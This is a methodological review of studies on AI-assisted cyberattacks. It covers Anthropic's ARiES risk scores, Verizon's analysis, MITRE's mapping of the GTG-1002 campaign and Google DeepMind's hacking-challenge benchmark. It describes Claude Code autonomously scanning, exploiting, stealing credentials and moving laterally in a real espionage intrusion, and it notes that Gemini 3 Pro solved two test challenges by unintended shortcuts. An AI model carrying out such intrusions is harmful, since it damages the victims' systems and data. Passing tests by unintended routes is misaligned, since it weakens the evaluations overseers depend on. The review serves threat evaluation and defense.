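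A traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact instead of adding them. Guru and colleagues explain their choice with the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose this case rates 0 for threat because the user meant no harm, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact (these values are invented):

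Product: 0 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0

Mean: (0 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.5

Multiplying the values gives this case a score of zero, even though a defender would want to know about it. If the values were instead scaled to the published maximums and added, the case would score 0 + 31.5 + 18 = 49.5 points, slightly above the study's average of 46.8.

Because the score is a sum, very different cases can get the same total. An ordinary criminal who rates 0.5 on all three signals would get 50 points, about the same as the user who built the exploit by accident. Anyone who uses the scores to choose what to test would need to see the three signals separately.

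Adding is also the wrong way to estimate losses, because an attack that never succeeds does no damage, however capable the attacker is. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models nine cyber risk scenarios, estimates the expected harm per year by multiplying the frequency of attacks, their probability of success and a third term. ARiES isn't designed to estimate losses, and a score of 80 doesn't mean that an attack is twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 40.

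ARiES also doesn't directly measure uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. It gives extra points for technical skill, but a skilled attacker may need AI less than a novice does.

### What the high-scoring accounts had in common

Lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, nearly 10 above the overall average.

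This finding may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely) "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". This may only mean that accounts using these techniques had the highest average scores. But if ARiES adds points for lateral movement, those accounts would score higher by design. The classifiers could have the same effect indirectly, since they contribute to the impact score and may rate moving through a network higher than writing code.

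Guru and colleagues checked for this problem with technical skill. They removed skill from the score and found that its correlation with the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The ranking of the accounts also barely changed. The top six stayed in the same order, and the two rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They report no similar check for lateral movement. The obvious one would be to remove every point that depends on which techniques an account used and see whether those 54 accounts still stand out.

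The number of techniques also correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), and it differed little between skill levels. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter announcement of the study, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A security team can therefore no longer assume that an attacker who uses many techniques is an expert.

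Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. This result is harder to interpret because ARiES gives more points for using the API and tools like Claude Code. If they compared total scores, the chat users must have earned more points elsewhere or the interface must count for very little. Since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, using it hardly distinguishes one attacker from another.

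Some techniques, including credential dumping and remote login services, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk actors than in the whole group. These ratios may come from very few accounts. Verizon reports that less than 1% of the 793 actors in its version of the data rated high or critical, which is at most seven. If Guru and colleagues' highest-risk group is roughly the same, two or three accounts could change a ratio considerably.

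### Whether attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to run sophisticated operations.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of over 22 percentage points. If each half contained about 416 accounts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points. But the share could have risen even if the attackers hadn't changed.

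Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Most obviously, Anthropic may have begun to catch capable attackers it would previously have missed. Better detection could also raise the scores themselves, because the impact signal includes classifier scores, and Verizon lists the "number of detection hits" among the signals that Anthropic uses to rate actors. If Anthropic added a classifier halfway through the year, an attacker who behaved exactly as before could have triggered more detections and received a higher score. Similarly, if more attackers moved to Claude Code in the second half, the change of interface alone would have raised their scores.

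The share above a cut-off can also exaggerate a modest change when many accounts score close to it. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues don't report the average for each half, which would have been more informative.

Nearly all of the increase in accounts rated "medium or higher" was from low to medium, since less than 1% of the accounts in Verizon's version rated high or critical. The increase is still concerning if medium-risk attackers cause most of the damage, but ARiES can't show whether they do.

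Guru and colleagues also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't support this, because those percentages are shares of the accounts they selected. The share could have risen even if fewer people had misused Claude.

Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by rescoring random samples of accounts from both halves with the same classifiers, without telling the investigators which half each account came from. This would remove the effect of changes in scoring, but not the effect of catching different people. Future years will be harder to compare with this one because Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques that go with high scores. The next collection will probably contain more of those techniques even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

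### Whether AI use moved to later stages of attacks

If attackers had become more dangerous, their choice of techniques should have changed too, but it changed only slightly between the two halves of the year. Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Developing capabilities, which includes writing malware, fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

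Anthropic's announcement presents these figures as a shift from getting into systems to working inside them. The full report calls the shift subtle. It says that the most common techniques barely changed and that the concentration in early stages stayed stable. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

These statements are compatible because the initial imbalance was so large. Suppose 70 of every 100 accounts developed capabilities in the first half. After a 12% fall, about 62 would still have done so in the second half, compared with 6 or 7 in 100 that used Claude for lateral movement over the whole year. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that attackers now use AI mainly inside networks, which the data don't show.

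Even the small shift is uncertain. Guru and colleagues argue that techniques such as account discovery imply that the attacker already has access to the network. But asking Claude to write a program that lists user accounts would get the same label as having Claude list them on a victim's machine, so the increase could come from malware with more features. Recording whether Claude wrote the code or ran it would settle the question, and Anthropic should be able to do this for Claude Code, where the logs include the commands.

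Guru and colleagues also saw more specialised actors building exploits and remote-control software in the second half, and more low-skilled actors using Claude in live operations. The second observation is better evidence for their conclusion because it concerns what people did with the model, but they give no figures for it.

### GTG-1002, the campaign that scored 100

The description of one espionage campaign supplies much of the detail missing from the totals. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and calls the attacker GTG-1002. According to MITRE, whose description is reproduced in Glexia's *C0062*, the attacker was probably linked to China and struck targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government in September 2025.

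GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The operators connected Claude to open-source security testing tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to other software. This let Claude run the tools itself and decide what to do with the results.

In the intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe, Claude first scanned and mapped dozens of the victim's internet-facing services. It then exploited a flaw that let it send requests through one of the victim's web servers to the internal cloud network. There it found administration pages and databases, collected login keys and access tokens, and used them to reach other systems. When it found infrastructure it hadn't been told about, it changed its approach. Finally, it gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records.

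A person directed the overall campaign and the final download of the data to the attacker's machine. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, a figure quoted in *GTG-1002*, an online article about the campaign. The estimate depends on what counts as a unit of work. If each scan counts as much as the decision to take the data, the AI's share will look very high.

GTG-1002 got the maximum ARiES score of 100, so it must have received full points for all three signals. But it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 was so dangerous because of its scaffolding, the code and tools around the model that let it carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions. They expect scaffolding to become the main difference between high-risk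 and low-risk attackers as more people use AI for the individual techniques.

The argument about scaffolding is plausible, but the score adds little support for it. ARiES has no published item for chaining stages. The closest items are custom-built tools, which count towards technical skill, and the use of an agentic interface, which most of the other accounts also used. GTG-1002 would also have earned points for intelligence linking the attacker to a government and for evidence of successful break-ins. The description of what Claude did is stronger evidence. Anthropic's later case reports describe agents that kept attacking while their operators were away, which also suggests that GTG-1002 was not an isolated case.

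#### Two mappings of the same campaign

MITRE has also mapped GTG-1002, which allows a rare comparison of two mappings of the same case. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, compared with Anthropic's 30. Three that Guru and colleagues name are missing from MITRE's list: logging in to other machines through SSH (a standard tool for remote access), exploiting remote services, and archiving the collected data.

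The first two belong to lateral movement. MITRE's description says that Claude performed lateral movement, but none of its 26 labels belongs to that category. MITRE instead recorded the use of stolen credentials on internal systems under Valid Accounts. If Anthropic had coded the campaign this way, the highest-scoring actor in the study would have lacked the technique that best predicted a high score.

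Neither mapping is necessarily wrong. MITRE cites Anthropic's public account of the campaign, while Anthropic could examine the activity on its own service. The two teams also used different versions of ATT&CK. MITRE's Generate Content label, which covers the reports Claude wrote during the attack, didn't exist in the version Guru and colleagues used. But if two expert teams differ this much on one of the best-documented cases, small differences between techniques across 832 short summaries don't mean much. Guru and colleagues don't report how consistently they assigned the labels.

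### What ATT&CK doesn't record about AI-run attacks

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has a gap because version 18 had entries for scanning a network, stealing a password and moving to another machine, but none for an AI agent that does all three in sequence and chooses each step itself. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry, but the mapping could only capture behavior that ATT&CK lists. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics and cover autonomous decisions, and Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE.

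In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, Forrester wanted Anthropic's original report on the campaign to include an ATT&CK mapping. MITRE has since made one. One label records that the attacker obtained access to an AI tool, and a note under another mentions that Claude collected data "without human direction". A reader can learn from the notes that an AI ran much of the attack, but no label records this, so nobody could search ATT&CK for similar campaigns or count them.

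There is a reasonable case for leaving ATT&CK as it is. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) points out that MITRE classifies behaviour, not tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. A stolen password gives an intruder the same access whether a person or an AI agent uses it, and many of the same defences apply. Adding an AI version of every technique would make the catalogue much larger but not much more useful.

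MITRE has added some entries that involve AI, including Query Public AI Services and Generate Content in version 19, released in April 2026. The security company SCYTHE notes that ATT&CK only adds techniques that attackers have used in real operations, so the inclusion of these two is evidence of use. But they describe using AI to prepare an attack, and the prompt injection entries added in October describe attacking an AI system. None of these entries indicates how much of an intrusion an AI agent ran by itself.

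Autonomy would probably work better as a separate field for each campaign than as another ATT&CK technique. Suppose two attackers use the same 30 techniques, but one approves every step while the other lets an agent carry out 25 steps in a row. Both attacks would have the same ATT&CK description. A field for the number of steps between human decisions, and another for who chose the targets, would show the difference. Evaluators need these fields because testing techniques one at a time would also fail to distinguish the two attacks.

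### Verizon's more reassuring analysis

Verizon's report came out before the Anthropic study and was less alarming. It covers 793 actors from March 2025 to February 2026, so nearly all of its data are the same as the study's. The median actor used AI for 15 techniques, and a few used 40 or 50.

Verizon wanted to know whether attackers use AI for unusual techniques or just to do familiar things more efficiently. It checked how many programs use each technique in MITRE's list of known malicious software and hacking tools. A technique used by dozens of programs is well established, and Verizon calls it rare if no more than one program uses it. The median observation involved a technique found in 55 known programs. Less than 2.5% of observations involved rare techniques, such as malware that loads before the operating system starts.

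Attackers mostly used Claude for things that other software could already do, such as disguising files or removing traces of an intrusion. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. In its view, companies need to respond faster but don't need completely new defences.

This is good evidence about the techniques, but Verizon cautions that "rare" doesn't mean new. Anthropic had sorted everything into existing ATT&CK entries, so the analysis couldn't have found a completely new method. It also counts one technique at a time, so every step of the GTG-1002 campaign could look familiar even though Claude combined them in an unusual way. Verizon acknowledges this and notes that the more novel cases involved chaining several stages together or letting an agent make decisions about targets.

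The 2.5% also doesn't cover everything in Anthropic's study. Verizon calculated it from 9,897 observations, almost 4,000 fewer than Guru and colleagues had. The 39 additional accounts in the later study can't explain the gap, because each would have needed about 100 observations, and the average was 17. Verizon probably left out techniques that can't be matched to a program, such as developing malware. Attackers could have used AI in unusual ways with those techniques without affecting the figure.

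#### Comparison with actual breaches

Verizon, unlike Anthropic, could also compare what attackers asked for with how real break-ins began. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, but only 16% of the breaches in Verizon's separate collection of incidents started with it, about the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write better English without helping them break into more companies. It adds that its data wouldn't show an increase in fraud against individuals.

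Exploiting software flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking in. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began this way rose from 20% to 31% in a year, making it the most common method. AI may have contributed to that rise, and Verizon finds the combination concerning, but the two collections share no cases that could confirm it. Verizon's 31% covers every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI, although ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) links AI to 31% of breaches in its headline.

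#### Why the two readings differ

Verizon and Anthropic mostly emphasise different parts of the same data.

| | Verizon | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 793 | 832 |
| Median techniques per account | 15 | 16 |
| Main question | Are attackers using AI for unusual techniques? | Which attackers are most dangerous, and is this changing? |
| Risk figure they emphasise | Less than 1% high or critical | Medium or higher rose from 33% to 56% |
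| Cases they emphasise | The typical account | The highest-scoring accounts, especially GTG-1002 |
| Advice | Keep the same basic defences, but work faster | Look for agents that chain stages together |

The two risk figures are consistent. Almost no accounts were rated high or critical over the period, but the share rated medium grew. Verizon reports the level of risk and Anthropic reports how it changed, so a reader who sees only one figure will get a misleading impression.

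They also address different readers. Verizon writes for companies deciding what to spend on security, and it matters to them that most AI-assisted attacks use methods that existing products can detect. Anthropic has to decide which behaviour to block before the next model comes out, so a single campaign like GTG-1002 can matter more than hundreds of ordinary accounts.

For the period they cover, Verizon's conclusion is better supported. It depends mainly on counts of techniques, which don't change when Anthropic adjusts its scores, while the rise to 56% could partly come from changes in detection. Anthropic's warning about agents is more useful for predicting what comes next, although its evidence in this study comes largely from one campaign. Verizon warned that its own assessment might be out of date by publication. According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, the report's findings predate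 the news about Anthropic's Mythos models.

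## From misuse records to attack chains to tests: Google DeepMind's framework

The two analyses of Anthropic's banned accounts describe what attackers did with a model, but neither gives an evaluator a test to run. Google DeepMind's framework was an early attempt to get from records of misuse to tests. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of a cyberattack would take fewer resources with AI, because they think the resources required keep many people from attempting sophisticated attacks. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take specialists months. If a model did much of that work, more attackers could find such flaws.

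Google DeepMind's team borrowed the idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a basket of typical household purchases. The team's basket contains typical cyberattacks, and evaluators would track how much each one costs an attacker as models improve. The method has four steps: choose the attacks, find the stages that cost attackers the most, write tests for those stages, and combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model. The team published work on the first three steps, but reported how many tests a model solved instead of the score.

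### What Google published about the 12,000 records

The framework's best-known source is a collection of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Rodriguez and colleagues link the collection to known hacking groups from more than 20 countries, of the kind that governments typically back. Ordinary criminals, who feature heavily in the forums and many of the later case reports, therefore probably account for few of these attempts.

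The team also consulted security experts from industry and academia. It reviewed a public list of major cyber incidents kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and read security companies' published accounts of attacks. It also used Mandiant's records, which reconstruct breaches phase by phase.

The paper shows very little of the 12,000 records. It includes 30 short examples sorted by attack stage and a chart of how common different techniques were within reconnaissance. It doesn't give matching figures for the other stages, so readers can't tell whether attackers asked for help with malware twice or ten times as often as with stealing data.

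The team also doesn't define "instance". If it means a prompt, one very active attacker could skew the collection. The intruder in the Mexican government breach typed 1,088 prompts, which would make up 9% of a collection of 12,000. If it means a conversation or a campaign, the collection covers much more misuse.

Google has good reason to keep the prompts private, since the prompts could show hackers how Google recognises them. But it could publish a table of the number of records per stage, and a sentence on what counts as one record, while revealing almost nothing.

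Even the 30 examples show that the stages fit the requests loosely. Reverse engineering a company's detection software appears under reconnaissance and again under delivery and exploitation. The request may have come up in two different attacks, or two people may have sorted similar requests differently.

### The attacks in the basket

The basket consists of what Rodriguez and colleagues call "attack chain archetypes", typical kinds of attack that each represent many real cases. They chose the archetypes based on how common the attack is, how much damage it does, and how much attackers are likely to gain from AI. They count seven archetypes, but their list, their table of past incidents and their analysis of bottlenecks all contain the same six.

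| Archetype | What the attacker does | A past incident | A similar request among the 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks a person into opening a file or giving up a password | Leak of Democratic National Committee emails, 2016 | Make fraudulent business emails more persuasive |
| Malware | Runs a malicious program on the victim's machine | WannaCry, 2017 | Add encryption to existing code |
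| Denial of service | Overwhelms a website or network with traffic | Attack on Dyn, 2016 | None |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts traffic between two parties | KRACK, a Wi-Fi weakness, 2017 | None |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk breach, 2015 | None |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 | No clear case |

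Only phishing and malware clearly match any of the published requests. The full collection may well include requests that match the others, and Google's earlier report mentioned a group that asked for code to flood a website with traffic. But a security specialist who had never seen a misuse record could have written the same list from ordinary breach reports.

The first two criteria, how common and how damaging an attack is, concern cyberattacks in general, with or without AI. Only the third draws directly on the misuse records, which the team combined with its own expectations of what future models could do. The team also used the records to estimate how likely each kind of attack was when it set priorities, but it didn't publish the estimates. So the records probably had some influence on how the team prioritized attacks but little on which attacks it listed.

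That choice is partly sensible. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do, so a basket built only from requests made in 2024 would have left out whatever AI was about to become good at, such as zero-day attacks. But the figure of 12,000, prominent in the paper's abstract, makes the choice of attacks look more data-driven than it was.

The archetypes also overlap. Phishing is a way to get in, malware is a tool, and a zero-day attack is one that exploits a previously unknown flaw, so one operation can involve all three. The table of past incidents lists a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing, although the team's definition of malware includes ransomware. Averaging a model's results across the archetypes would count some skills more than once.

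### What each stage costs an attacker

The team then looked for bottlenecks, starting with Mandiant's records and listing the hard parts of each archetype. For SQL injection, these include finding an input field that accepts database commands and getting past the website firewalls that block such commands. For a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker has to get onto the path between two computers and then deal with encrypted traffic.

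These lists are plausible but unranked. For malware, the listed bottlenecks are writing the program, hiding it, delivering it, keeping it running, and communicating with it, which cover nearly everything an attacker does with malware. The team therefore ran a survey to quantify the stages.

#### How the survey worked

Rodriguez and colleagues picked thirteen attacks since 2010 that did or could have done exceptional damage. They include Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and the data breaches at Target, Equifax and Marriott. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat them. Each expert reviewed two attacks, so seven attacks had two reviewers and the other six had one.

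For every stage, the experts read a detailed description of what the attackers had done. They estimated how many days of work the stage would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI tools, and how much it would cost in things like hardware. They gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Afterwards they read each other's reasoning and could revise their numbers. Where only one expert had estimated an attack, a second gave anonymous feedback.

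The team converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total. The team called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for that attack.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the total | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
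| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

If the cost is all labour, the salary doesn't affect each stage's share of the total, because doubling the salary doubles the cost of every stage. The dollar figures would be far too high for a criminal who earns $20,000 a year, but that criminal could still spend about 36% of the effort on weaponization. The salary changes the shares only if the totals include other spending, such as hardware, because a higher salary makes that spending a smaller part of the total.

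#### What a cheaper stage saves

To estimate what AI saves on a whole attack, multiply the stage's share by the reduction in its cost. If a model halves the cost of weaponization, the attack gets about 18% cheaper:

0.5 × 35.94% = 17.97%

Halving the cost of installation saves only 1.6%:

0.5 × 3.20% = 1.60%

Even a model that did all the installation work for free would save the attacker 3.2%, less than a fifth of what the first model saves.

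By the same arithmetic, it is hard to make a whole attack cheap. An attacker with a fixed budget who saves 18% per attack can afford about 22% more attacks, which is a noticeable change but not a drastic one. Even if weaponization were free, the total cost would fall by less than half. To halve it, a model would have to take over nearly all of both weaponization and reconnaissance.

#### Averages below the threshold

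The seven averages must be taken over all thirteen attacks, rather than only those in which a stage was a bottleneck. The team defines a bottleneck as a stage that takes at least 10%, so an average over only bottleneck cases could not be below 10%, and four of the seven are. The averages also add up to about 100%, as they should if they cover every attack.

A stage with a low average can therefore still be a serious obstacle in some attacks. Installation averages 3.20% but was a bottleneck in two attacks, where it must have taken between 10% and 21% of the resources on average.

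Weaponization can take a much larger share of an attack's resources than its average suggests. It took less than 10% in each of the four attacks where it wasn't a bottleneck, so it must have averaged between 47% and 52% in the other nine. Halving the resources it needs in a typical attack of that kind would save about a quarter of the total, rather than the 18% implied by the overall average.

SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software, also distorts the figures for the last stage, actions on objectives. Without it, that stage's average share of resources falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and its average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. For one attack out of thirteen to change the share that much, the experts must have attributed about 97% of SolarWinds' resources to that stage. Weaponization would average about 39% without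 SolarWinds. The top three stages would stay in the same order, but a different choice of attacks could easily give different numbers.

#### Whose costs the survey measured

The survey estimates costs for a skilled professional, so it is best suited to measuring throughput uplift, where AI lets capable attackers do more. It measures capability uplift poorly. For example, installation might take an expert four days and be impossible for an amateur. A model that explained it step by step would then enable an attack the amateur could not otherwise carry out, but the survey would show only a 3.2% cost saving.

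The experts also knew how each attack had turned out. They estimated the resources needed for a known plan, while the original attackers had to come up with one and presumably abandoned several others. A good AI assistant may save the most time on planning and dead ends. The team asked for a second estimate of the minimum resources a sophisticated attacker would need, partly to avoid counting past mistakes. But this moves the estimates further from what actual attackers use.

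None of the thirteen attacks came from the misuse records, and nearly all took place before chatbots were widely available. They are also far more ambitious than most of the misuse in any corpus. The survey therefore describes what it takes to do catastrophic damage, which is what Google DeepMind most wants to prevent, while the 12,000 records describe what hackers routinely ask for. The team never shows that catastrophic attacks and routine misuse have the same bottlenecks.

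Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that evaluators have neglected evasion, obfuscation and persistence (keeping access to a machine), and that AI could be a substantial threat in these areas. The misuse data support this, at least as far as demand goes, since most of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to avoid detection. But persistence belongs mostly to installation, the lowest-cost stage in the survey, and evasion isn't a stage of the attack chain. An attacker has to stay hidden throughout, so the survey spreads the cost of hiding over all seven stages without totalling it. Asking the experts how much of each stage's cost went into avoiding detection would have tested one of the team's main conclusions.

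Despite these problems, looking for bottlenecks is clearly better than testing whatever is easy to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, also advises identifying the stages of an attack where a model's help would be necessary or especially valuable.

### The 50 challenges

After identifying the bottlenecks, the team commissioned 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, a security testing company now called Irregular that also works for Google's competitors. All are capture-the-flag exercises, and all are private because a model may have seen the solutions to public ones during training. In Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, Claude Opus 4 solved 65% of a set of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 52%. Irregular grouped that set by hacking skill, such as cryptography or web exploitation, rather than by attack stage.

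Rodriguez and colleagues used three kinds of challenge. In the first, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single service or machine. Challenges of this kind are deliberately narrow so that the model can't get in another way, such as with a stolen password. In the second, it has to carry out an operation without setting off detection software. In the third, it has to reach a goal in a simulated network of several machines.

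The evasion challenges are the most clearly linked to the misuse records, in which hackers asked how detection software works and how to disguise code. Most of the other challenges are linked much more loosely. The team says it wrote the challenges from "first principles" of security, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised answers but also means that no challenge reproduces a recorded request.

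The team lists 32 of the 50 challenges by stage and describes the other 18 as variants of these. The list doesn't follow the costs from the survey.

| Stage | Challenges (of 32) | Example | Average share of attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 | Active scanning | 19.20% |
| Weaponization | 4 | Exploiting a public-facing application | 35.94% |
| Delivery | 4 | Cross-site scripting | 8.30% |
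| Exploitation | 8 | SQL injection | 9.82% |
| Installation | 3 | Exploiting remote services | 3.20% |
| Command and control | 4 | Protocol tunnelling | 6.40% |
| Actions on objectives | 4 | Encrypting and exfiltrating data | 17.60% |

Exploitation has twice as many challenges as weaponization, although weaponization costs attackers almost four times as much. The team wanted broad coverage, and weighting the results by cost could have corrected the mismatch, but nobody did this. If a model improved only at exploitation, its benchmark score would therefore rise by far more than an attacker's costs would fall. The stage labels are also rough. One weaponization challenge is about using valid accounts, which most analysts would regard as a way of gaining access.

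Some of the archetypes are hard to find in the list of challenges. The list covers SQL injection and man-in-the-middle attacks, but no challenge obviously involves denial of service, and none requires a model to persuade anyone. Yet phishing comes first in the basket of archetypes, and the published misuse records include several requests for more convincing emails. Finding a hidden string of text can't show whether an employee would have believed a phishing email. Testing that would require human participants, or at least a simulated one.

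#### How the first model scored

The model had 30 turns per attempt, with one command per turn. An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands, their results or the model's other text. Experts sorted the challenges into four levels of difficulty, partly by comparing them with public challenges.

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and fairly small model that Google has long since replaced. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges:

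| Level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow simple orders) | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Easy (common weaknesses, not well hidden) | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Medium (several steps) | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 0 of 12 | 0% |

The model made 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, and 209 of them (16%) succeeded. If each challenge got the same number of attempts, the model succeeded about two times in three on the 12 challenges it solved and never on the other 38. This suggests that the model either had a skill or lacked it, and that luck played a small part.

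Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't carry out a full attack or help much with a damaging one, and the results support that for this model. They also wrote that current frontier AI gives attackers more speed and scale but no disruptive new abilities. The claim about speed and scale must come from the misuse records, since the tests didn't measure speed. Even in early 2025, results from one small model were weak evidence for a claim about frontier AI.

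### Whether solved challenges measure cost

Rodriguez and colleagues planned to measure how long a task takes with and without AI, how often the model succeeds, how much skill the user needs, and how easily the attack can be repeated on other targets. They would then combine these four measures into the cost differential score, possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks. They reported only the success rate.

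With the survey's shares, the score itself would be easy to calculate. Suppose a model cuts the cost of weaponization by 40% and of reconnaissance by 50%, and doesn't help with anything else. It would save the attacker about 24% of the total:

0.4 × 35.94% + 0.5 × 19.20% ≈ 24%

Getting the 40% and the 50% is the hard part. An evaluator would need to know how long each challenge takes a person and what resources the model's attempts use, including the time somebody spends supervising it. The team had experts' estimates for whole stages of historical attacks but published no times for the 50 challenges, so there is no way to convert 12 solved challenges into days saved.

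A single estimate of human time makes it possible to compare the cost of an attack by a model with the cost of one by an expert. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was the first to get through the whole network, in 3 of 10 attempts. At Google's salary figure of $500,000 for 2,000 working hours a year, 20 hours of expert work would cost $5,000. The model averaged 3.3 attempts per success, so it would be cheaper than the expert if each attempt cost less than about $1,500.

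In that calculation, a failed attempt wastes only a little money, which is true in a test. In a real network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, and the attacker may then lose access that took weeks to get. A model that succeeds 30% of the time is therefore much more useful for work the attacker can do on their own computer, such as writing malware, than for moving through a victim's network. Success rates for the two kinds of task shouldn't count equally towards a cost score.

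The comparison with an unaided expert can also exaggerate the savings. Many criminals don't write their own tools, because they can find or buy ready-made ones. If a working phishing kit costs $50, a model that builds one in ten minutes saves the criminal at most $50, no matter how long an expert at Google would have taken to build it.

Solve rates still provide some evidence about cost, though they are better for ruling out large savings than for measuring them, at least until models begin to solve nearly every challenge. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a challenge, it probably can't take over that task, and the attacker's costs there will fall only as far as the model can help a person do the work.

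### How Google has used the tests since

They soon did, at least on the first set. Google DeepMind now uses the 50 challenges to decide whether a new Gemini model needs stronger safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, defines critical levels that a model shouldn't reach without extra protection. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A lower alert threshold is meant to warn the company that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

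Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the most detailed results. It calls the tests the "key skills" benchmark and groups them under four skills: reconnaissance, tool development, tool use, and operational security (staying hidden). Operational security now has its own category, but the tests are less closely linked to the survey, which gives a cost for each of seven stages. Reconnaissance is the only one of the four skills with a cost in the survey.

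The benchmark has also replaced older tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes three other sets of challenges that Google had used, ranging from undergraduate exercises to professional ones from the training platform Hack the Box. Google retired them with Gemini 3 Pro because they added little to what the key skills tests already showed.

On the twelve hard challenges, the scores rose quickly:

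| Model | Hard challenges solved | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 of 12 | 10 to 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | 50 to 200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 of 12 | 75 |

Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds, so a model given more attempts is more likely to solve it. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, 53% in 75, and 87% in 200. Some of the progress from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 may therefore come from more attempts. More attempts can't explain the jump to Gemini 3 Pro, which got fewer than the 100 given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro had better tools, including web search, and Google DeepMind warns that the models' results aren't strictly comparable.

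Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges, two of them by a shortcut the designers hadn't intended. Google DeepMind counted those two because experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved both the intended way. Without them, the score would be 9 of 12, still well above the previous models' scores. Counting them was the right choice for a safety test, because attackers can use unintended methods too.

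Counting a task as solved after one success in 75 attempts is also reasonable if the question is whether a model can do it at all, but it makes the benchmark even less useful for measuring cost. A task the model completes once in 75 attempts looks the same in the table as one it completes every time, though the first might cost an attacker 75 times as much.

#### The harder set

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed above it. The old tests could barely distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one, so Google DeepMind relied on a second set of 13 challenges from the same supplier. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, look around inside, and exploit a second flaw. The new set covers all seven archetypes, which implies that the original 50 challenges did not cover them all.

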